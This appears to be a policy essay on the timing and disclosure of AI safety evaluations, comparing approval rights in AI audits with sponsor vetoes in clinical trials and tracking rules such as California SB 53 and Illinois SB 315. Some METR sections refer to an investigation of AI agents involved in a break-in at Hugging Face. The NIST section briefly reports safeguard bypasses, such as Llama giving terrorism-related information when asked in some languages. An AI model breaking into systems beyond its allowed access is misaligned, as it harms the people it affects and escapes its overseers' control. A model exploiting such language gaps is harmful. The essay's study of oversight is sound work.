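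The messages in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The index doesn't show whether they asked any developer to change a model. A public list of reviews, with their dates and whether officials requested changes, would show this without disclosing any findings.

Requests for records are too slow to replace such a list. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for its refusal, almost three times the maximum length of a review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's request backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. At that pace, someone who filed a request on the first day of a 30-day review would get an answer 141 days after the review ended.

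### The report that NIST did not publish

Governments can also hold back findings that have little to do with national security. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells a Wired investigation.

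Participants tested Meta's Llama language model, the AI platform Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants also tested NIST's own guide to AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. The organisers completed a report, but NIST had not published it when The Decoder wrote about it in 2025.

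All the accounts of the motive come from unnamed people. Several told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, which would mean the decision was made under President Biden. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden. One participant suspected that the new administration's hostility to work on diversity played a part, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. These accounts make political caution plausible, but they don't establish who stopped the report or whether anyone formally decided to.

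The delay did harm whatever the motive. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they could start fixing the problems, but businesses that had built products on Llama had no report to warn them that its safeguards were weaker in some languages. NIST could have told them without describing the attacks. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing and for a revision of NIST's guide. The report would have been most useful before then. Its criticism of the guide contained nothing an attacker could use.

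### What the law requires companies to report

A law can set in advance who gets a finding and when. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026. The European entries come from artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Illinois entries come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) and Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026). The entries for SB 813 and the federal bill come from Kalkar and colleagues and, for the federal bill's secrecy rule, from PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

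| Rule and status | What companies must report | To whom and by when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 | Safety framework, a report on each high-risk model, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office gets the framework within five business days of its completion, the model report before release, and incidents by severity (two days if they affect critical infrastructure) | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risks |
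| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, a transparency report on each new model, risks from internal use, critical incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services gets incidents within 15 days and internal risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. An authority must hear of imminent danger within 24 hours | The framework, and the transparency report by the time of release, both with permitted redactions. Incidents appear only in anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
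| Illinois SB 315: signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | The state's emergency agency and attorney general get incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger. The agency gets risk summaries every quarter from 2028 | The framework, transparency reports before deployment, and audit results under the law's publication rules. The state's first annual report is due in January 2029 |
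| California SB 813: enacted in September 2026 | Nothing. It lets organisations qualify as official verifiers | Not applicable | No report required |
| FRONTIER Act: a federal bill, not law | The largest developers would need an assessment every six months by a licensed verifier | The Commerce Department | Assessment reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests |

California and Illinois require companies to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have violated such a rule. But a company chooses the release date, and it can comply by publishing the report just before launch, when nobody has time to act on it. For reports to inform the decision to release a model, a law would have to require publication a certain number of days in advance.

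The European code is the only rule in the table that limits how long a company can delay outsiders' findings. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models for monitoring after release, and must not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. Their disclosure policies must allow publication within 30 business days (about six weeks), unless a heightened systemic risk (a large-scale danger) justifies a longer delay. That limit is close to the deadlines in software security. The rule covers models already on the market, so it can help customers but not people who want to influence a launch.

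Governments generally get information much sooner than the public. Under the Illinois law, companies must report a critical incident to the state within three days, but an incident in early 2027 might not appear in an official public report until January 2029. Companies also send the state's emergency agency quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. California lets a company propose its own schedule for those summaries.

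Illinois goes further than other states by requiring audits, which neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act does (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit and framework duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Other states are trying voluntary approaches. Connecticut is starting a pilot that lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to publicise good results but not bad ones.

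The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the strongest case for confidential reporting because it would let officials act on the information they receive. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. If it overrode the Illinois audit requirement, Americans could lose audit results that the state law makes public and get federal assessments they have no right to read.

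Representatives from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two House committees that day. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

For now, the federal government relies on the White House accord that several developers signed in September. The accord isn't legally binding, names no agency to supervise it, and has outside auditors report to a committee of each company's board, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls on their models, both by 31 December, and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments requires them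 to publish what the auditors find.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to inform the public while keeping sensitive findings confidential. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, and a business using the model would get the findings relevant to its own system. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. If the FRONTIER Act required the Commerce Department to publish such a statement within ten days of each assessment, and to say whether it had asked for changes, outsiders could at least tell that officials had acted.

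## Whether approval rights change what is published and when

Supporters of approval rights say that a company's review doesn't change evaluators' conclusions. Evaluators who want editorial control expect companies to delay or block the most damaging reports. Most contracts for AI evaluations are secret, so the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared sponsors' rights with what later appeared in journals.

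### Sponsors' rights over clinical trials

An ethics committee must approve a clinical trial before it starts, and the committee keeps a copy of the protocol, which sets out the plan and often the rules on publication. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined 44 Danish protocols from 1994–95 for company-initiated trials. Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack on academics*, reports that they used Danish records because they couldn't get access to British ones. In 22 of the 44 trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained other limits, such as a right to review the manuscript first. None of the articles about the trials mentioned these terms.

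The researchers also read 44 protocols from 2004. The share in which the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript had risen from half to 61%, according to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). A Danish drug industry body accused the researchers of scientific misconduct over the study, but two later studies also found such limits were common.

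The 1994–95 sample included only trials that had led to a publication, so it could not show how many reports a sponsor had stopped. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) also included unpublished trials. It started with 894 protocols for randomised trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003, and kept the 647 trials that involved a company. By April 2013, 388 of those (60%) had led to a full journal article. Of the protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and 393 of these allowed the company to reject manuscripts or at least review them.

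Kasenda and colleagues planned to count rights to reject separately from rights to review, but the wording was often so ambiguous that they merged the two. The merged count makes the study less useful for judging approval rights, because a company that can only review a paper cannot stop its publication.

Readers of the articles seldom learned about these rights. Of the 240 published trials in which the company could reject or review manuscripts, 177 were reported in articles that did not mention the agreement. In another 18, the authors' statements suggested that they could publish freely.

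*Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) separated the rights more clearly. Paludan-Müller and colleagues used freedom of information requests to get documents on 42 Danish trials with company involvement that ethics committees had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the trials. Investigators had to follow the sponsor's comments on a draft in 13 trials and could ignore them in 14. None of the consent documents told patients about limits on publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the files, so they could not publish detailed examples.

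These studies counted what sponsors could do, but a survey published in 1997 by David Blumenthal of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues asked university life scientists what had happened to their results. Nearly 20% of the 2,167 researchers reported a delay of six months or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Their reasons included patent applications, intellectual property disputes and protecting commercially valuable results. But 28% of the 410 scientists who reported a delay (about 115 people, or 5% of the whole sample) said it was meant to slow the spread of undesired results. Rennie (1997) pointed out in *Thyroid Storm* that it is unclear whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted those delays.

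### The Synthroid study

Rennie was an editor at the medical journal JAMA, which published Blumenthal's survey in the same issue as a paper that a drug company had delayed for years. The paper was about Synthroid, a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone prescribed for an underactive thyroid. In 1987 Synthroid's maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three rival products. Both Dong and the company expected Synthroid to do better.

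The contract that Dong signed in May 1988 barred her from publishing the data without the company's written consent. University rules forbade such clauses and allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment on a paper, plus another 60 if it wanted to apply for a patent. But the university did not yet require a central office to check contracts like Dong's, and its lawyers later reassured her that such clauses had never prevented publication.

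*Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997) reports a trial in which 22 women took each of four levothyroxine products for six weeks, in random order. The researchers found the products bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbed similar amounts of the hormone from each at a similar rate. Most patients could therefore switch to a cheaper version.

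At the end of 1990, Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study's methods and how Dong had run it, although its own staff had visited about three times a year to monitor the work. Two university investigations in 1992 found only minor problems. Dong's team made many changes to satisfy Boots and submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994.

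After five expert reviews, JAMA accepted the paper in November and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it on 13 January, after a university lawyer told her that Boots could rely on the clause and that the university would not defend the researchers if the company sued. Boots was trying to sell its drug business, and the German company BASF bought it in March for $1.4 billion.

In July 1995, while the clause kept Dong's account of her data out of print, company employees published their own analysis of the data, which reached the opposite conclusion. It appeared in a journal where the lead author was an associate editor, and it did not credit the researchers who had done the study.

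The Wall Street Journal revealed the dispute in April 1996. On 7 November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now owned Synthroid, that the company had broken the law on how companies may describe their drugs, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. On 25 November Knoll agreed not to block the paper, and JAMA published it on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged. Knoll apologised for having stopped it but still argued that the study was flawed.

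The paper came out more than six years after Boots received the results. The veto directly accounts for 812 days of that, counted from JAMA's original publication date. Most of the rest was spent arguing about the draft, which the university's 30-day limit on comments was supposed to prevent. The veto may have prolonged those arguments too, because Dong had a strong reason to seek agreement with a company that could forbid publication.

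Dong's team estimated that switching patients to cheaper products could save $356 million a year, and the Los Angeles Times put the possible cost of the whole delay at more than $2 billion. The consumer group Public Citizen made a much lower estimate in its *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*. It calculated that buyers would have saved at least $258 million at wholesale prices from 1993 to the spring of 1996 if Synthroid's market share had fallen from 85% to 25%. These estimates depend on how many doctors would have changed their prescriptions. Even after the paper appeared, one specialist advised patients to stay on the product they were taking.

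### What the medical evidence shows about cause

The Synthroid case is strong evidence that a veto can delay a finding. The paper had passed peer review and had a publication date when Dong withdrew it because of the clause, and JAMA published the same text after the company gave way. We can infer little from the case about how often this happens. People know about it because a newspaper investigated it, and Blumenthal told the Los Angeles Times that no scientist in his survey had reported interference as bad as this.

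In a rough comparison using figures from Kasenda and colleagues, 240 of 393 trials (61%) led to an article when the company could reject or review manuscripts, compared with 28 of 39 (72%) when the protocol ruled this out. If the company's rights caused the whole difference, they would have prevented about 42 articles. But with only 39 trials in the second group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

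Other differences between the trials may matter more. The remaining 215 protocols either did not mention an agreement or referred to a separate document. Of those trials, 120 (56%) led to an article, a lower rate than in either other group. The trials whose protocols mentioned no agreement were smaller on average, which may have made their results harder to publish. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether companies had used their rights, and say they cannot estimate how far the agreements delayed or prevented publication.

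Scientists also leave results unpublished when nobody stops them. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, describe a follow-up of American studies in which 124 were unpublished, only 6 of them because a journal had rejected them. In surveys, authors mostly said they had not submitted a paper because the results were negative or they lacked the time, interest or resources. Companies can also influence a paper without a veto. In the sample from Kasenda and colleagues, 67% of the articles had at least one author employed by a company.

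A better test would compare similar trials with and without approval rights to see whether unfavourable results took longer to appear where the sponsor had a veto. Even this could mislead, because a sponsor may insist on a veto when it has most to lose. In Dong's case, a clause that everyone had treated as routine became important when the results threatened the company's main product during a sale. A long record of routine approvals may therefore be a poor guide to how a company will handle a report that could seriously harm it.

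### What METR has disclosed about company reviews

METR discloses when a company had to approve one of its reports, so its readers know more about the terms of publication than readers of most clinical trials do. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's 2025 reports on GPT-5 and gpt-oss. METR disclosed the same condition for its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

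Sato said METR had removed three things from the GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from a checklist of assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim results METR had sent the company on 1 August. He said the removals had not affected the report's conclusions or tone.

The checklist matters because METR relied on OpenAI's assurances. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, OpenAI said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that training had not put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published summaries of these statements but had not verified them independently. If a company removes the exact wording of an assurance, readers cannot check whether it left room for exceptions.

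METR reported that the only material edit to its gpt-oss review was deleting a reference to OpenAI's unpublished draft, and that its conclusions had not changed. METR had compared that draft with the final paper when it criticised OpenAI's answer on clear criteria for dangerous abilities. The published review kept the criticism but included less of the evidence for it.

OpenAI's approval of that review counts in the company's favour, because it shows that OpenAI will let evaluators publish some criticism. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI would let them publish more serious findings. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk in the areas assessed, and had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5, so OpenAI had little reason to block either report.

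Approval did not always cause a long delay either. METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared on the days OpenAI released those models. The gpt-oss review appeared on 23 October 2025, 79 days after the model's release, but METR has not said how much of that time OpenAI spent reviewing it. The launch-day reports show that OpenAI can approve a report quickly when it wants to, which makes a contract with no deadline harder to defend.

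### Reports without an approval right

The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 could not veto the report on the industry as a whole, but METR let each one leave the project unannounced at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. This option worked like a veto over that company's part of the report. All four stayed to the end, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left.

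METR also wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts could be published. METR made minor edits after the companies commented on the advance draft. The public report came out 64 days after the assessment period ended on 16 March.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weakly supported claims is normal editing, but METR describes a standard for unflattering claims in particular, and a favourable claim with equally weak support might have stayed in.

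The report on the Hugging Face break-in was a harder test of these arrangements because it concerned a serious failure at a single company. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. Nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI's internal records, so the company could redact most of what the report might contain.

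OpenAI used its approval right partly to limit quotations. The researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100 extracts from the AI agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some numbers. Where possible, the two sides agreed on wording to tell readers about a redaction, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

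The company's comments went beyond confidential information. In response, the researchers corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their substantive claims, but their worry about deterring other developers also affected what they chose to edit and redact. A change of emphasis can matter even if every claim stays the same, because fewer readers will notice a serious failure if it is described in the tenth paragraph instead of the first.

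| METR report | Company's main control | Changes METR disclosed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Approval | Removed checklist details, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and context on interim results | Day of the model's release |
| gpt-oss | Approval | Removed a reference to an unpublished draft | 79 days after the model's release |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Redaction, and an unannounced exit | Removed some supporting details and made minor edits | 64 days after the assessment period |
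| Hugging Face break-in | Redaction | Limited quotations, removed some numbers, and edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone | 10 days after the last visit |

The researchers disclosed the most extensive editing for the Hugging Face report, over which they described no approval right. This suggests that taking away a company's veto will not remove its influence over how evaluators write. It does not show that redaction rights lead to more editing than approval rights, because the report was longer and more embarrassing than the others, and the researchers may have disclosed its editing more fully.

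The Hugging Face report also came out quickly. OpenAI's decision to invite the researchers back delayed it more than the final review did, and the extra visits improved the evidence. The researchers had about 285 records of individual agents' work for the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end. A strict deadline at the end of the first visit would have made the report much less complete.

### FrontierMath and secrecy about funding

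A contract can also allow a result to be published while keeping the funder's role secret. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to many of the problems and solutions. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

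In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the organisation should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's involvement. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set from the company so that it could check results independently.

The mathematicians had to decide whether to contribute before they could learn who was paying and who would see their work. They needed that information by the day they agreed to write problems, but the disclosure came after many of them had finished. Readers of the original announcement also lacked a fact they needed to judge the benchmark's independence, much as readers of the Danish trials did not know about the sponsors' rights. The secrecy does not show that OpenAI's score was wrong.

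### Are unchanged conclusions reassuring?

METR's statements support the developers on one important point, that OpenAI's approval process did not change METR's conclusions in the cases where METR described its effects. METR volunteered information about edits that it could have left out, and its researchers' reputations would suffer if a former colleague contradicted them. There is no good reason to think OpenAI rewrote the findings of the reports METR published.

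This evidence can't show whether OpenAI would block a report, because readers can examine only the reports that the company allowed. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists only published reports, so readers can't tell from it whether a company stopped a report or an evaluator abandoned one.

Even if a company had approved every report so far, it would be hard to tell how often it would reject one. METR's partnerships up to September 2026 included nine evaluations of OpenAI's models. Suppose OpenAI had the right to approve all nine reports and approved every one. If it had a 28% chance of rejecting each report, it would still approve nine in a row about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), so nine approvals can't rule out a rejection rate of about a quarter. The calculation also assumes that every report is equally likely to be rejected, but a company is much more likely to block one that could stop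 a launch or damage a sale of shares.

Supporters of approval could point out that nobody has produced an AI equivalent of the Synthroid paper. This is some evidence for their view, since AI researchers talk to journalists and some have left their employers in protest. But a blocked report may be hard to reveal if the evaluator's contract is confidential. Boots had Dong's results for more than four years before it stopped the paper, and the public learned of the dispute more than a year after that. By comparison, OpenAI began reviewing METR's reports only recently, so a similar dispute may not have had time to surface.

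Company review has removed supporting details from AI evaluations and has probably softened some reports. So far, nobody has shown that it has reversed a published conclusion, and only the companies and evaluators could say whether it has stopped a whole report from being published. The risk is serious enough to justify asking for better records, because a company could supply most of them without revealing secrets.

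### Records that would settle the question

Antidepressant trials show how useful a complete list of studies can be. McGauran and colleagues describe a comparison of the FDA's files on these trials with the medical literature. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which it considered negative or questionable, 22 were unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published gave the impression of a positive result. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

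The comparison was possible because the FDA had a record of trials that never reached a journal. The comparison shows that the published literature was misleading, but not why each trial was missing from it. No similar record exists for AI evaluations.

Knowing that a study exists can also help outsiders get its results. McGauran and colleagues work for a German institute that assesses medical treatments. When the institute reviewed the antidepressant reboxetine, it knew that at least 4,600 patients had taken part in 16 trials, but it had usable data on only about 1,600 of them. Pfizer refused to provide the rest, but handed over most of the missing reports after the refusal attracted wide publicity. The institute then changed its conclusion from "no statement possible" to "no benefit proven".

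The register of evaluation agreements proposed earlier, to test whether approval rights make companies more generous with access, could also show what happens to the reports. Each entry would need only a few more facts:

- when the evaluation began and ended, or why it stopped early
- when the evaluator delivered a draft, and when the company answered
- what kinds of changes the company asked for, and which ones the evaluator made
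- when the report came out, or who decided not to publish it

An entry for an unreleased model could use a code name until launch. Evaluators would have to make the entry when work begins, because if they waited, the register could omit evaluations that never led to a report. Developers would also have to change contracts that make the terms of an evaluation confidential.

A register wouldn't give a quick statistical answer. Detecting a gap as large as the one in Kasenda and colleagues' data (61% against 72%) would take about 300 evaluations with an approval right and 300 without. METR's updates list only a handful of company reviews and evaluations each year, so the whole field may take many years to reach those numbers. The dates would be informative sooner. If a company regularly approved favourable reports within a week but took two months over critical ones, a few dozen entries might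 reveal the pattern.

Evaluators could record how a report changes during review, which dates can't show, by depositing each draft with an independent archive on the day they send it to the company. After an agreed period, researchers bound by confidentiality could compare the drafts with the published version and report how many criticisms were removed, moved or softened. They could do this now for the Hugging Face report if OpenAI and the evaluators agreed, since the private versions already exist.

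Some evaluations are announced before their results are published. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Reuters, the two were still working out what Faculty could examine and how it would report its findings. Because Anthropic announced the work, outsiders can ask what happened if no report appears. They could ask sooner if the announcement had included a publication date.

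## How quickly findings lose their use

How quickly a finding loses its use depends on how soon people make the decisions it could inform and how soon the thing it describes changes. A drug acts on the heart in the same way for decades, but an AI model may have a successor within months.

### A heart trial published thirteen years late

In 1980 doctors in Nottingham tested lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, on patients who had just arrived in hospital with a suspected heart attack. Irregular heartbeats often come before an early death, so most doctors assumed that suppressing them would save lives. The team randomly assigned 48 patients to lorcainide and 47 to a placebo for six weeks. Lorcainide reduced serious irregular heartbeats, but nine patients who took it died, compared with one who took the placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time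 in a hundred, according to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a later paper on statistics.

John Hampton, the trial's senior author, explained in the James Lind Library that the deaths didn't worry the team because they had designed the trial to measure heart rhythm, and the rules of clinical trials required them to treat an unplanned result as an idea for later studies. The Lancet and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper immediately, the manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the researchers moved on to drugs that dissolve clots. In 1993 someone remembered the trial during a coffee break. The leading journals rejected the paper again, and it was accepted elsewhere only after the researchers added "publication bias" to the title.

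The case suggests how much harm a long delay can do, though it isn't evidence about vetoes, because no contract or sponsor held the result back. Earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead", according to the 1993 paper, as quoted by McGauran and colleagues. Doctors widely prescribed drugs of the same class during the 1980s, and large trials published in 1989 and 1992 then showed that such drugs increased deaths.

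Ten deaths are too few to settle much, so the warning would have been weak by itself but more useful in combination with other trials. Hampton cites a 1988 review of 14 trials of lidocaine, a related drug, in which the odds of early death were about a third higher with the drug, with a range of uncertainty from 2% lower to 95% higher. In a rough calculation, adding the lorcainide deaths raises the estimate to about 46% higher, with a range from 4% to 105% higher. One small unpublished trial would therefore have been just enough to exclude "no effect" by the usual statistical standard. The calculation is only a guide, because it combines results for two different drugs.

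Doctors might have ignored the lorcainide data too. Chalmers (2015) points out in *The true lorcainide story* that even without these data, reviews from the late 1980s had already shown that the drugs were likely to be lethal, yet doctors kept using them and researchers kept testing them.

The finding lost most of its remaining value for doctors when the much larger trials came out in 1989, and by 1993 cardiologists could learn little from it. It has since been more useful to people who study why research goes unpublished.

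### The Facebook and Instagram studies of the 2020 election

In August 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced a project with outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to study the effect of its platforms on that year's US election. The company did not expect results before mid-2021. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* on 27 July 2023, almost nine months after the November 2022 midterm elections.

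For three of the papers, researchers changed what consenting users saw for about three months around the 2020 election. Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of Facebook's or Instagram's usual ranking. Other groups on Facebook saw no reshared posts, or fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. None of these changes measurably affected political polarisation. Anyone who wanted to change the platforms' feeds before the midterms, or to argue against changing them, had to do so without this evidence.

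Some of the delay was ordinary, since the team had a very large amount of data to analyse and the journals put the papers through peer review. Meta's role probably slowed the work too. To protect users' privacy, only the company's staff could handle the raw data, so the academics had to wait for them to process it. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but did not consider the project a model for future collaborations, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

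Meta had agreed in advance not to block any paper because of its findings, so a veto doesn't explain the timing. But a company that controls the data and decides how many staff to assign can still slow a project. It is unclear how much of the 31 months between the end of the experiments and the first papers was due to the researchers' dependence on Meta.

The papers still came out more than 15 months before the 2024 presidential election, in time for debates about how platforms should rank posts. But they described the platform as it had been three years earlier, during an unusual period. In a 2024 comment in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the experiments, so users with the ordinary feed may have seen less misinformation than usual. The methods have stayed useful longer than the findings, and other researchers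 can use the same designs on today's platforms if a company lets them.

### How quickly developers replace their models

Three years is a very long time for an AI model. Six developers released or announced models within twelve weeks in mid-2026, according to the dates in Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. On 16 July, xAI announced Grok 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.

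A single company's models can follow each other almost as quickly. After Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to cybersecurity firms at first, as thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, described that spring. Opus 4.7 was available by May, Fable 5 came out in June, and METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Public releases also understate the pace inside the company. Three models that Anthropic had not released finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

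A new model can change a result a great deal, though it doesn't make every result about the old one wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% and the later GPT-5 scored 75%, though the company ran the two tests differently. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, reported scores on four other tests rose by about 6 to 15 points.

People also keep using old models after a successor appears. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) collects the dates on which companies withdraw models. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 16 months after its release, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's retirement for 11 December 2026, also about 16 months after release. A finding about a model therefore stays useful longer to people who depend on that model than to people who want to know what the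 best AI can do.

If a finding is useful for *L* days after a model's release and is published *D* days after that release, the share of its useful life that remains is 1 − *D*/*L*, or zero if *D* is larger than *L*. The table compares this share when the useful life ends with a successor's release after six months and when it ends with the model's retirement after 16 months.

| Time from release to publication | Share left if a successor ends its use after 6 months | Share left if retirement ends its use after 16 months |
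|---|---|---|
| 45 days, the approval period in the worked example | 75% | 91% |
| 92 days, as with METR's May review of Anthropic's risk report | 49% | 81% |
| 281 days, the median in Iacono's sample of studies | None | 43% |

These shares are calculated as if a finding were equally useful throughout its life. A customer choosing a model in its first month would lose more from a 45-day delay than the table suggests, because the choice may be hard to reverse.

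### The age of models in published research

Academic studies often test AI models that are old by the time the results are published. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the time between a medical paper's publication and the release of the newest model it names. Across 5,775 papers, the average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials, usually the strongest kind of evidence about a treatment or tool, and three months for preprints, which are posted before peer review.

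Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the pace of research. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other papers. But that group included only 22 trials, and slow research could still be part of the cause, because a trial that began with a current model in 2023 and took two years to publish could also end up in the discontinued group.

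Some researchers start with an old or weak model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in thousands of papers with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests, so its results exclude publication delay. The median paper's model was 10.5 points behind on an index of general ability, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated many of them. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

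Iacono's sample is much smaller but includes more kinds of research. In 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Iacono chose the studies for their variety, so these numbers don't describe the whole field. One paper came out three days after its journal accepted it, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old.

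An embargo delays fast work proportionally more than slow work. Another 45 days would make the model in a typical journal article from this sample about 11% older at publication, and the model in a typical preprint 80% older. Third-party evaluators who test a model around its launch work at a speed closer to that of preprints, so they lose more of the advantage of being early when a company takes six weeks to answer.

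### Delays in reports about AI developers

Google opened a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

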